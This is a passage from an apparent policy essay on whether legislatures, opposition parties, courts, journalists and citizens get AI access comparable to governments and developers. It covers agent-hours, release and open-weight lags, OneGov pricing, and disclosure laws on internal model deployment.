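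How much the gap matters depends on the job. Suppose a thorough search of the statute book for ways to take over an election commission takes 5,000 agent-hours and divides neatly among agents. The legislature's 1,000 agents would finish in five hours and the developer's 30,000 in ten minutes. That difference wouldn't matter if the vote were a month away. But a plotter might want to run a hundred such searches, covering areas such as the courts, the broadcasters and the electoral map. The developer could finish them all in about 17 hours, while the legislature would need about 62 eight-hour working days with its agents doing nothing else.

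A head start makes this worse. In 30 days at the August rate, the developer's agents would work 21.6 million agent-hours. At 8,000 agent-hours per working day, the legislature would need more than ten years to match that. Getting access a month late may therefore leave the legislature nearly on par with the developer for reading a bill, but far behind in an open-ended search.

### A court, a newspaper and a party

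A court can have the best model and still be at a disadvantage if only the government's model can search the evidence. Suppose the government dismisses three election officials, citing poor performance, and they claim the real reason was political. The court's AI can read every relevant precedent in an afternoon, but the evidence is in personnel files and ministry emails. The government's copy of the same model can search those records and help its lawyers choose which ones to cite.

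The two sides do not have comparable access in this dispute. An order to disclose the government's files would help the court, but a better model would not. Many courts can already order disclosure, and AI makes this power more useful because judges can now cope with a million pages. If the government can refuse by claiming secrecy, the court still lacks comparable access.

Comparable data should mean the records relevant to a given case or evaluation. Courts should not have all the government's data, because permanent access to tax and police records would give them much of the surveillance power that people fear in a government. Under this test, METR's arrangement with Anthropic is defensible in excluding customer data, which an evaluator of models has little need for. Its exclusion of model architecture is easier to dispute because, as NDTV reports, information that companies regard as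 crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

A newspaper that has downloaded an open-weight model close to the frontier might have the opposite problem. It has more control than any subscriber, but its computers cannot run the model. Tan and colleagues call weights on their own "inert", because only a small elite has the money, computing power and engineers to use them. The newspaper could run a smaller model on its own machines and accept worse results. It could also rent chips, but the company that owns them could cut it off, so the newspaper would lose much of the independence that made the weights attractive. Tan and colleagues also note that the licence for Meta's Llama models is explicitly revocable, so a newspaper could keep a working copy and lose the right to use it.

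The weights are less useful to a newspaper than an ordinary subscription for producing tomorrow's edition, but they are valuable as insurance. If a supplier closed the newspaper's account during a political crisis, the newspaper could take its copy of the weights to a university that has the right machines.

The hardest case is a political party that has the same AI access as the government, but from a supplier that can read its queries. Tan and colleagues describe how AI companies' own coding software captures a programmer's prompts, corrections, preferences and sometimes sensitive files. A party's queries would be at least as revealing, and might include the seats it expects to lose, the weak points in its leader's record and the legal challenges it plans to file. If a hostile executive or a government that can pressure the supplier reads them, the party's use of AI becomes a source of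 intelligence for its opponents.

None of this appears in a comparison of models, computing power or dates. It fits best under permissions, since somebody can read the party's queries but nobody in the party can read the president's. The party can reasonably demand that the same people monitor both sides under the same rules, for example auditors whom neither side appoints alone. It cannot simply demand complete privacy, because monitoring is what makes it acceptable to let anyone use a model without safeguards. Stronger protection for queries could also limit what the supplier sees.

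### Judging a claim of parity

When a government or a company claims that an institution has the same AI as those in power, the useful questions concern both sides:

- Is the comparison with a customer, an employee, or the head of state and the chief executive?
- Which version does each side use, and who outside the developer has checked?
- What will the model do for one side that it refuses to do for the other, and which systems can it act on for each?
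- How many agent-hours a day can each side pay for, and how much of the output can its people check?
- What records and tools can each side's model use, and can the weaker side compel disclosure of the records it lacks?
- When did each side get access, and what could the stronger side do in the meantime?
- Who can read each side's queries, and who can end its access?

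## What legislatures, opposition parties, courts, journalists and citizens would gain

An institution that got good answers to all those questions would usually still need a task its AI can help with and the legal power to act on the result. A committee might use AI to find a suspicious transfer in the budget in an afternoon, but it would then need the power to summon the minister who ordered it. Institutions differ considerably in which of these they lack most.

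### Legislatures

A legislature checks a government by passing or refusing its bills, controlling its money and questioning its officials. This takes more reading than members and their staff can do. A model could compare a long bill with the laws it amends and list every power that would move to a minister. It could follow a budget line through ten years of accounts, or compare an official's testimony with what the same official told another committee two years earlier. Hearing transcripts are mostly public, and a clerk can check the two passages in a minute.

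Some congressional staff already use AI for legislation and oversight. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that one Republican aide writes appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot. His subcommittee has used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. People familiar with House operations said that one reason for adopting AI quickly was to keep pace with the executive branch, because a House that fell behind could not oversee it effectively.

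Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, says in *Can Congress Use AI?* (Tews 2026) that the US House allows ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, while the US Senate allows all of these except Claude. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and roughly half were in use by August 2026. Some members have banned AI from their offices, and Wilson still meets staffers who have never written a prompt.

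A chatbot licence is a modest form of access. Under a Senate memo published in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, every Senate employee is to get a free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT, and Copilot Chat is available to all. But Copilot Chat can't see any Senate data that a user hasn't put into the prompt, so a staffer can paste in a bill but can't ask what the committee's own files contain about a contractor. It is even less clear what access is available to staff who oversee the intelligence agencies. Aides who handle classified material work under strict protocols, and The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that neither party on the Senate Intelligence Committee explained how its staff may use chatbots.

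Congress causes some of the delay itself. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson (2026) told a House subcommittee that approval of a new tool often takes more than a year because every submission goes through the same security review, regardless of risk. She asked for a total of $2.15 million for training, faster reviews and trials of AI at eight agencies that support Congress.

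One of those agencies, the Congressional Research Service, has tested AI on bill summaries for years and still has a backlog of thousands of bills. The acting Librarian of Congress, who oversees the service, had told the subcommittee that it could not accept a single hallucination, meaning a made-up fact or citation. Wilson objected that no AI system can meet that standard, so expensive tools will sit unused. The librarian's caution is reasonable, since members might vote on the basis of a false summary, but they also vote on bills that have no summary. The service could publish machine-written summaries with a clear warning and remove the warning once an analyst had checked them.

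Legislatures with the fewest staff would probably gain the most. Lawmakers in South Dakota have no full-time staff, and Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator, told the Post that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation. AI gives her help she never had, but she has no colleague to catch its mistakes. If most members of a small chamber relied on the same model, they might all miss the same clause. They would also depend on a company they may have to regulate.

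### Opposition parties

An opposition party has to explain what the government is doing wrong and be ready to replace it. AI could do work that the party lacks the staff for. A finance team of four could cost an alternative budget and rerun the figures whenever the government changed its own. The party's lawyers could test a dozen grounds for challenging an emergency decree before choosing two to argue. The party could also use AI to persuade voters during election campaigns.

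The Senate's free licences go to every employee, so the minority's staff get the same tools as the majority's. The tools may still suit an opposition's work poorly. The Copilot that House staff use declines requests to criticise a party or politician, so a minority staffer who wants a sharp rebuttal to a president's speech has to use something else. The restriction applies to both parties, but it hinders the opposition more because its job is to criticise the government.

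Forethought reasonably wants a similar rule, under which government AI would not serve partisan interests, since a president should not use a ministry's AI to plan his re-election. But opposition parties do partisan work, so they would need a separate right to use AI for it, on accounts that the government does not run.

It is hard to say which parties would hold that right. Forethought proposes sharing confidential information about AI projects with legislators from all "major" parties, but its list of who should have access to sensitive capabilities includes all parties. In many countries a few people can register a party, so "all" could include people who want to use the model for fraud. A ruler could also sponsor compliant opposition parties and point to them as proof that outsiders have access. If the law limits access to "major" parties, the people in power may get to decide which ones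 qualify.

Short Money, Britain's public funding for opposition parties in the House of Commons, offers a partial model for deciding which parties get access. A party qualifies if it won two seats at the last general election, or one seat and at least 150,000 votes. This rule leaves officials little discretion, but it excludes any party founded since that election, even one that may be the ruler's most serious rival. An access scheme could let a court admit new parties based on signatures or polling, though this would work only if the government had not already filled the court with loyalists.

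Opposition parties also need government documents. In the US Congress, the majority generally controls subpoenas, so a department can ignore the minority's request for its emails. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag can force it to set up a committee of inquiry. An opposition with that right could learn more about a dubious contract using an ordinary chatbot than an opposition limited to public records could learn using a frontier model.

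### Courts and defendants

Courts have the strongest legal powers of any counterweight. A judge can order a ministry to produce its files and can void its decisions. Judges are short of time, and AI could help them check precedents and build timelines from the evidence. It could also add to their workload if it lets anyone draft a plausible lawsuit in an evening.

The best evidence on judges' use of AI is a survey by Northwestern University researchers, who drew a random sample of 502 US federal judges and got 112 replies in December 2025. According to LawSites' *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026), 61.6 percent of respondents had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. The margin of error is about nine percentage points, judges with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply,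 and usage may have grown since.

Most of the judges who used AI used it cautiously. Thirty percent of respondents did legal research with it, and 1.8 percent drafted orders, opinions or other documents filed in a case. The most common tool was the AI built into the legal database Westlaw, used by 38.4 percent, compared with 28.6 percent for ChatGPT and 0.9 percent for Claude. Some of this caution comes from experience. One judge wrote that a law clerk had asked AI for a memo out of curiosity, and 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes how Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, blamed errors in an opinion on an intern's use of AI and then banned it in his chambers.

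Judges like these would get little from a right to the newest model. They need tools whose citations they can check quickly, and they need training. In Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026), 45.5 percent of respondents said the court administration had not provided AI training. Of the judges who recalled being offered training, almost three quarters attended.

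Defendants also need access. Suppose prosecutors seize a defendant's phone and use AI to search 200,000 messages for the 30 that look worst, while the public defender has dozens of other clients and no such tool. US prosecutors have had a constitutional duty since *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) to disclose evidence that favours the accused, but a defender who receives 200,000 messages still has to find the ones that help. AI could help find them, which would make the right to disclosure far more useful. The judge's own access does little here, because judges mostly decide on what the two sides bring to court.

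### Low prices for three branches

The General Services Administration (GSA), an executive agency that handles much of the US government's purchasing, has negotiated low prices on AI for federal institutions through a programme called OneGov. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Offers Claude to US Government Workers for $1* notes that OpenAI's $1 offer of August 2025 was open only to the executive branch, not to Congress or the courts.

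Anthropic's offer a week later covered all three branches of government. GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have Claude for up to a year for $1. Executive agencies could order it through GSA's usual purchasing schedule, while Congress and the courts first had to approve it and then buy it through their own contract channels. Separate approval rightly keeps the executive from choosing software for judges, but it also meant that the branches could start at different times. The Senate had still not approved Claude in June 2026.

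The announcement promised frontier models with continuous updates. But according to *GSA OneGov Initiative*, an order sheet from the reseller Carahsoft, buyers got only Haiku and Sonnet, Anthropic's smaller models. A legislature that relied on the deal would have had a good recent model, but not Anthropic's best.

The offer also depended on the president. In February 2026 Donald Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Nextgov/FCW's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) reports that GSA then terminated the OneGov deal, which ended access to those contracts for the legislative and judicial branches as well. A federal court paused the directive on 26 March, and GSA (2026) restored Anthropic's products. Congress could still have bought Claude in other ways, but the president's order had closed a cheap route for both Congress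 and the courts.

Companies have since begun to replace the nominal prices with usage discounts. Will's (2026) *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* reports that Google extended its offer of Gemini for $0.47 per agency after it expired in November 2026. But GSA agreed to a 27-month deal with OpenAI, starting in October, that charges by usage at half price. MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount* describes a similar deal for Claude, open to all three branches and to state, local and tribal governments, with no minimum purchase.

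Paying by usage suits an office that uses AI occasionally. It works less well for a committee that has a week to examine an emergency bill and wants to run hundreds of agents, because the committee's budget was fixed months earlier. A ministry with a much larger budget could absorb the cost more easily.

### Journalists

A newspaper can investigate officials without anyone's permission and tell the public what they want to hide. It can buy AI from a company, as any other business can. AI could help most with large sets of documents. The Panama Papers, a 2016 leak from a law firm that set up offshore companies, ran to about 11.5 million files, and hundreds of journalists worked on them for about a year. A good model could do much of the first reading and find links for reporters to confirm, such as one between a minister and a company registered in his cousin's name.

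Reporters cannot issue subpoenas, so they depend on leaks, public records and willing sources. AI can draft better records requests, but an agency can still refuse them or take two years to reply. A newspaper would then gain more from a stronger records law with short deadlines than from a more capable model.

Uploading a leaked file to a chat service may also put the source at risk, because the company that runs the service receives a copy and prosecutors may be able to get it with a court order. Reporters could instead process leaked material with an open-weight model on their own machines, but they would then have a weaker model for their most sensitive work.

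Equal access to AI could leave journalists' sources worse off. A government with AI can compare the details in a published story with records of who opened which file, printed it or met a reporter. The newspaper's AI can flag details that might identify the source, but it cannot check them against the government's records. Legal limits on searching those records for a journalist's source would protect the source better than any model the newspaper could buy.

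### Citizens

Most people deal with the state through an office that has refused a benefit, raised a tax bill or lost a form. AI can explain the refusal, find the rule behind it and draft an appeal before the deadline. It can also tell someone when a case is hopeless or when they need a lawyer. The person still needs a right of appeal and an official with time to hear it. If AI helped ten times as many people appeal, an agency with the same number of hearing officers would either develop a long backlog or hand the decisions to software.

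Citizens also check a government by acting together. AI helps a tenants' group with no money write leaflets, translate them and plan a meeting, but it does much less to persuade people to turn up. It may also make letters to legislators a weaker sign of public concern. Congressional staff already use AI to sort constituent mail, so a citizen's AI assistant may soon be writing to a legislator's, and those letters are easier to discount than a hundred people in a town hall.

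Citizens' access to frontier AI currently depends on what they can pay and what companies give away. A Brookings proposal for public AI models includes a federal agency, the Centers for AI Services, that would offer them to all US consumers at a reasonable cost. The proposal envisions an agency on the scale of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had about 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion in 2023. It warns that people cannot depend on a technology that each new administration might dismantle. A government-run model would also be poorly suited to challenging that government, so citizens would need the option of a private one.

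### Regulators and foreign governments

Regulators often have the legal power to inspect a company but know less about its systems than its own staff do. Forethought proposes giving auditors of AI companies the same AI research capabilities as the companies' employees. Government safety institutes already test some models before release, but an institute that reports to the president is badly placed to investigate him.

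Foreign governments are harder for a domestic ruler to capture. They have their own analysts and can impose sanctions or shelter exiles. But their interests may conflict with those of the country they watch, and a ruler can easily dismiss their warnings as interference. An ally given strong AI capabilities may also misuse them or lose them to a rival.

### Whether access turns into effect

Better tools do not always produce better final results. The clearest measurements come from software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers in the same week a year earlier, because many people in a present-day comparison group might be using AI privately.

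Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 percent more commits (saved batches of changes) and worked on 50 percent more projects. Their releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by only 30 percent. The number of new apps grew in most of the four app marketplaces the economists examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

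Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with people's work at the later stages, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a shortage of the other. A standard formula with that elasticity shows the consequence. Let A be the amount of AI-assisted drafting and H the amount of human review, both starting at 1 and, for illustration, counting equally:

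Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If drafting doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21 percent. If drafting rises tenfold, output rises by 26 percent, and any further increase in drafting adds less than one percentage point. But if drafting rises tenfold and review doubles, output rises by about 150 percent.

The general pattern probably carries over to public institutions. A parliament has limited time for debate, a judge has to stand behind a ruling, and a reporter has to call the people in the story. One Republican press secretary told the Post that her office could "churn out so many op-eds" if it were more comfortable with AI, but newspapers would not print more of them and readers would not have more time to read them. An institution that wants more from AI should therefore spend some of its money on people who can check and use the output.

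Demirer and colleagues warn that their percentage estimates may not extend beyond software, where AI is most advanced. The developers they studied had also chosen to adopt the tools, whereas about half of the House's Copilot licences were unused. The first effect could be smaller in institutions that resist AI.

Some of a counterweight's work should also be judged by the value of a single finding rather than by volume. An opposition party that finds the loophole in the election-commission example gains a great deal, even if it publishes nothing else that month. A lawyer can check a single answer quickly, so the need for human review may take away little of what AI contributes.

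Institutions also keep some human stages on purpose. A second reading of a bill gives opponents time to organise, and a judge's written reasons let the losing side appeal. A ruler who wants to act fast can drop such steps in his own office and let AI systems both draft and approve decisions, but a court that did the same would lose much of what makes it a court. So even with identical AI, the side that respects procedure may speed up less than the side that ignores it.

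### Who needs capability and who needs legal power

Legislatures have the most to gain from AI itself, because they already control public money and can call witnesses but have too few staff to read what the government sends them. This is especially true of small legislatures and of committees that can already demand documents. The exception is a legislature whose majority is loyal to the president.

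Opposition parties would gain the next most, because AI can do much of the work they lack the staff to do. They would gain most in analysing public material such as bills and budgets, and in lawsuits where they have a right to sue. To investigate what a government has kept secret, they need the right, as a minority, to obtain documents more than they need a better model.

Judges already have legal power, and for now they would gain more from training and reliable tools than from frontier models. Their rulings also depend on officials obeying them, and AI cannot ensure that. The case for early access is stronger for defence lawyers, because the law already entitles them to evidence that they often have no time to read.

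Journalists and citizens can get a lot of use from ordinary AI, but they have the least legal power of these groups. They would most need records requests that agencies have to answer, protection for sources, and appeals that a person with authority will hear.

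## How far the public lags behind the developers

A legislature with strong legal powers can still lose to a government that got a better model first. How far behind it is depends partly on how it reaches the model, because three different lags separate outsiders from a developer's staff:

- Release lag is the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and its release to the public.
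- Restriction lag is the time until the public can do everything with a model that the developer's staff can do with it. It may never end, because the developer can keep safeguards on the public version indefinitely.
- Open-weight lag is the time until somebody publishes a downloadable model that matches the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves.

A newspaper that subscribes to a frontier model gets it later than the developer does (release lag) and with safeguards that limit its use (restriction lag). If the newspaper runs a downloaded model instead to protect its sources, it can remove the safeguards, but it still faces release lag, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones (open-weight lag).

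### Why months are a poor measure

The same four months can mean a small disadvantage or a large one, depending on how fast models are improving. Researchers often measure progress by task length, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. If task length doubles every D months and an outsider is L months behind, the developer's model can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

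2^(L/D)

If D is four months, close to what the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in May 2026, the factor is 1.4 for a lag of two months, 2 for four months and 4 for eight months. With an eight-month lag, the government's model might complete a job that takes a lawyer a full day, while the opposition's completes one that takes two hours.

How far a given lag leaves the public behind depends on how quickly AI improves. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. With a seven-month lag, developers' models could complete tasks 1.6 times as long as the public's models could at the slower rate, and 2.3 times as long at the faster one. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before it released the model in March 2023, so a lag of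 that length is not new, but it would leave the public further behind now.

Computing power also made a large difference in the Lyptus tests. GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model, managed hacking tasks of about 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. That 3.4-fold increase corresponds to ten months of progress at the rate since 2024. If the result carries over to other work, a legislature that got the same model as the president on the same day, but with a fifth of the tokens, could be most of a year behind.

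Task length is least reliable as a measure for the newest models, which matter most here. Tests contain few tasks that take people several days, so once a model completes most of the long ones, researchers can only say that its limit is beyond them. METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the public's model and the developer's both exceed 16 hours, any estimate of the ratio between their task lengths is mostly guesswork.

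Whether the gap is growing also depends on the scale used to measure it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen at a constant rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a four-month lag equals a gap of about five points, which would grow only if scores rose faster. Neither scale measures political advantage, which also depends on the task.

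### From the developer's staff to the public

Outsiders usually cannot calculate a model's release lag because they don't know when the developer's staff started using it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is unusual in giving that date.

| Model | First internal use | Limited release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | None; the public got a later model, Fable 5, on 9 June |
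| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | "Weeks before launch", no date given | 3 September 2026, to selected customers | Followed the limited release |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | No date published | None | None; OpenAI shelved it in September 2026 |
| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | No date published | None | None by early October 2026 |

Before staff could use Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems, its first such review. Six weeks later it gave the model to partner organisations that maintain important software, but decided against a general release because of the model's hacking skills. The public waited until Fable 5 came out, 15 weeks after the first internal use. With D at four months, the partners' delay corresponds to a factor of 1.3 and the public's to 1.8.

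Both figures are rough. Staff began with an early version, so part of their head start was with an unfinished model. The 15-week figure is right only if Fable 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff may also have had a newer model by June, in which case the public was still well behind.

Anthropic's terms also limited the partners to cybersecurity, so a parliament among them could not have used the model to analyse an emergency bill.

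OpenAI says only that it rolled Astra out internally "weeks before launch". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) dates the launch to 3 September. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that customers in OpenAI's Daybreak programme and a select group got access before the model was broadly available. A buyer who needed Astra in the first week of September therefore had to be in one of the groups OpenAI admitted early.

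Restriction lag is harder to date. OpenAI classifies Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, because with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore released it with stronger protections against harmful hacking. These matter little to a party that uses Astra for legal research, but they could greatly hinder a legislature that wants to test whether a ministry's voting software is secure, and would do so until OpenAI vets the legislature or relaxes the rules.

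The last two rows of the table have no lag to calculate yet. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. OpenAI has also published mathematical work by a model it has not released, so outsiders can read the results but cannot use the model. An average of release lags includes only models that eventually came out. If developers leave more of their best models unreleased, the average could stay flat or even fall while the public drops further behind.

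Some outsiders get models before the public does. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates that companies and testers have published. An AI model did most of the research and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries may be wrong. The longest recent window was for GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before its release in August 2025. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of serious risks. Parliament's own experts would need more than three days of early access to plan for a model's effects before a government could exploit them.

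### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. For each day of the period, it took the open-weight model with the highest index score and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times on resampled data. It counted the closed model as not clearly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of those runs.

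That test is lenient, and when the researchers required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average difference in score was 8 points. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so it takes almost seven months to gain 8 points, which is closer to the stricter test's result.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, between two closed models from November 2025, GPT-5.1 at 149.7 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

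Epoch AI gives two reasons its estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public tests. Leading companies also do not always release their most capable models, so the comparison leaves those models out.

*How far behind are open models?* (2026) estimates the size of the first problem using 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For a given score, it counts the months between the first closed model to pass it and the first open one. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same scores in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. By mid-2026 the lag was about 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones, and it had been growing since R1.

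Private benchmarks may overstate the lag. Researchers who run private tests often rent open models from outside hosts, and a badly configured host can lower the scores. Closed models may also have been exposed to some supposedly private questions. Still, the public and private benchmarks show a similar trend, and a newspaper's real work probably resembles a private test more than a public one, because models can't have been trained on documents that haven't leaked yet.

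Every figure of this kind measures how old a closed model is when an open model matches it, and cannot predict when an open model will match today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, scored 51 on a widely used index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had a score of 60 on the same index in June 2026. Anyone relying on GLM-5.2 therefore had to compete with users of Fable 5, even though a lag of 3.4 months sounds small.

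Access is most contested for hacking skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag there at six to seven months as of October 2026, based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cyber index. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from an earlier range of six to ten. Lyptus found a lag of 5.7 months, which is also its estimate of how long the length of hacking tasks models can handle takes to double, so closed models could handle tasks twice as long as open-weight models could. The estimates agree on roughly half a year, but it is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's figures suggest that it is in hacking, while the broader comparisons suggest the opposite.

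AISI regards these months as time for defenders with the best closed systems to prepare before similar skills become available without safeguards. A hospital can use the delay to repair its software, although a newspaper has to work with a weaker model in the meantime.

An office that relies on its own machines is further behind. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year. With D at four months, a year's delay is a factor of 8. A newspaper that rents larger machines could do better but would still trail the developer. If the developer's staff use a closed model for three months before its release, and an open model matches it six months after release, the newspaper is nine months behind the staff, a factor of 4.8.

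### Why automated research could widen the gap

Suppose a developer releases each model four months after its staff first use it. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, the staff's model can handle tasks twice as long as the public's. If AI takes over much of the research and the doubling time falls to two months, the staff's model can handle tasks four times as long, and at one month, 16 times as long. As long as the release delay stays the same, halving the doubling time squares the ratio between the two.

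The public's lag could grow because a developer's staff use the newest model to build the next one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average. People can misjudge their own productivity, and a fourfold gain would not necessarily make models improve four times as fast. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview could not yet compress two years of AI progress into one. It attributed the model's gains to other causes, but said it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model.

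METR's November estimate suggests that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If the doubling time halved, an outsider who stayed four months behind would have gone from trailing by a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2, or from 2 to 4, depending on the original doubling time. But METR's result covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't cover efforts such as capturing an election commission.

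The lag could also grow. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading companies can automate the work of AI researchers, their scarcest workers, and so increase their lead. Companies that publish open-weight models would then take longer to match each new closed model, unless they automated their own research about as quickly.

Competition and the need for revenue, however, push developers to release models sooner. A developer has to pay for its chips, and it earns nothing from customers on a model that only its staff can use. If it waits, a rival may release something similar and take the customers. Open-weight models add to the pressure. If anyone will be able to download a capability in six months, a developer can charge a premium for it only until then. When Astra came out, Constellation Research described OpenAI as trying to recover after falling behind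 its rivals' pace of releases. Commercial pressure may help explain why OpenAI released Astra within weeks despite the model's "Critical" rating.

But commercial pressure only pushes a developer to sell something better than its rivals sell. A developer can do this with a smaller or more restricted model and keep its strongest one for research. Chips are also limited, and those used to serve customers cannot run experiments at the same time. If internal research becomes more valuable than sales, a developer may prefer to serve fewer customers. Competition also protects the public less if only one or two companies are near the frontier, since each can then withhold its best model without losing much business.

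### What the law makes visible

A parliament could compare its model with the developer's only if it knew which model the developer's staff were using. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how far the law required companies to disclose this as of January 2026.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, have nearly identical rules. Both define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks from internal use, review those risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and send regulators a confidential summary of their risk assessments every quarter.

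The EU's AI Act is less explicit. It covers systems put into service "for own use", which Kwon and Casper read as including internal deployment. Its research exemption applies to systems built solely for scientific research, so using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. They also think that most models in regular internal use would count as on the market once staff connect them to tools and company systems. Yet they expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of a company's safety processes for internal-only models, because the detailed model reports apply to models on the market. These two views seem to conflict, and when they wrote, nobody had tested when an internal model counts as on the market.

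Kwon and Casper identify three gaps that recur across these laws and a proposed US federal one. The simplest is unclear scope. Neither state law defines "extensively", so a developer whose engineers rely on a new model every day might still describe that use as testing.

Static assessments can become outdated because companies can change internal models continuously. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and gives it new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but the company decides which changes to report and can judge each one too small. The EU's code calls for new assessments when capabilities change, but it also relies on the company's own judgement.

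The remaining gap is in information, because a released model leaves traces, such as customers' complaints and researchers' tests, while an internal one may leave none. Under the proposed federal law, officials could demand a model's code and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. New York requires large developers to register every two years, which identifies the companies but not what their staff are using. California has no register, though it protects certain employees who report risks. Both states require companies to report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, but if a plotter used a model that worked as intended, there would be no reportable incident unless someone recognised the plot.

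Even if companies followed these laws perfectly, most counterweights would learn very little about access lag. The quarterly summaries cover catastrophic risk, and a company could write an honest one without mentioning how much better its internal model is than the one it sells. In California the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the legislature, but the law doesn't require them to. An opposition party or a newspaper gets only what the company publishes.

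Charnock and colleagues propose more specific disclosures about models that developers use for sensitive internal work, even if the same models are also on sale. They group the questions into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and single out four that would reveal much at little cost to companies:

- what worrying behaviour the company monitors in its models, and how it would respond
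- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models in relevant fields
- what safety measures apply to the internal models
- how much of the work on the training process a human expert reviews, and how

One proposal is for developers to publish a report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changes significantly. The public would get a high-level version, and regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details.

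The most useful question for comparable access is how internal and public models differ. A legislature that learned that a company's internal model had become much better at law or persuasion could ask for access before the government bought the model. Other questions on the fuller list would also help, such as how many employees can use the internal models and how much of the company's inference compute those models use. Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing details about computing power could prompt rivals to race, which is a reason to give those figures to a parliamentary committee in confidence.

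They considered asking how long each internal model had been in use, but gave this lower priority. That may be sensible for judging risk, but it is the wrong choice for judging access, because nobody can calculate a release lag without knowing when internal use began. A company could disclose that date with little downside once the model was public, as Anthropic has already done for Mythos Preview.

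Someone would still have to check the answers, and Charnock and colleagues accept that a company could understate what its internal models can do. They point to a 2026 assessment for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. An evaluator with that access could also compare each internal model with its public counterpart and, if its agreement with the company allowed it, report the difference to legislators.

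## What company promises of AI for everyone commit them to

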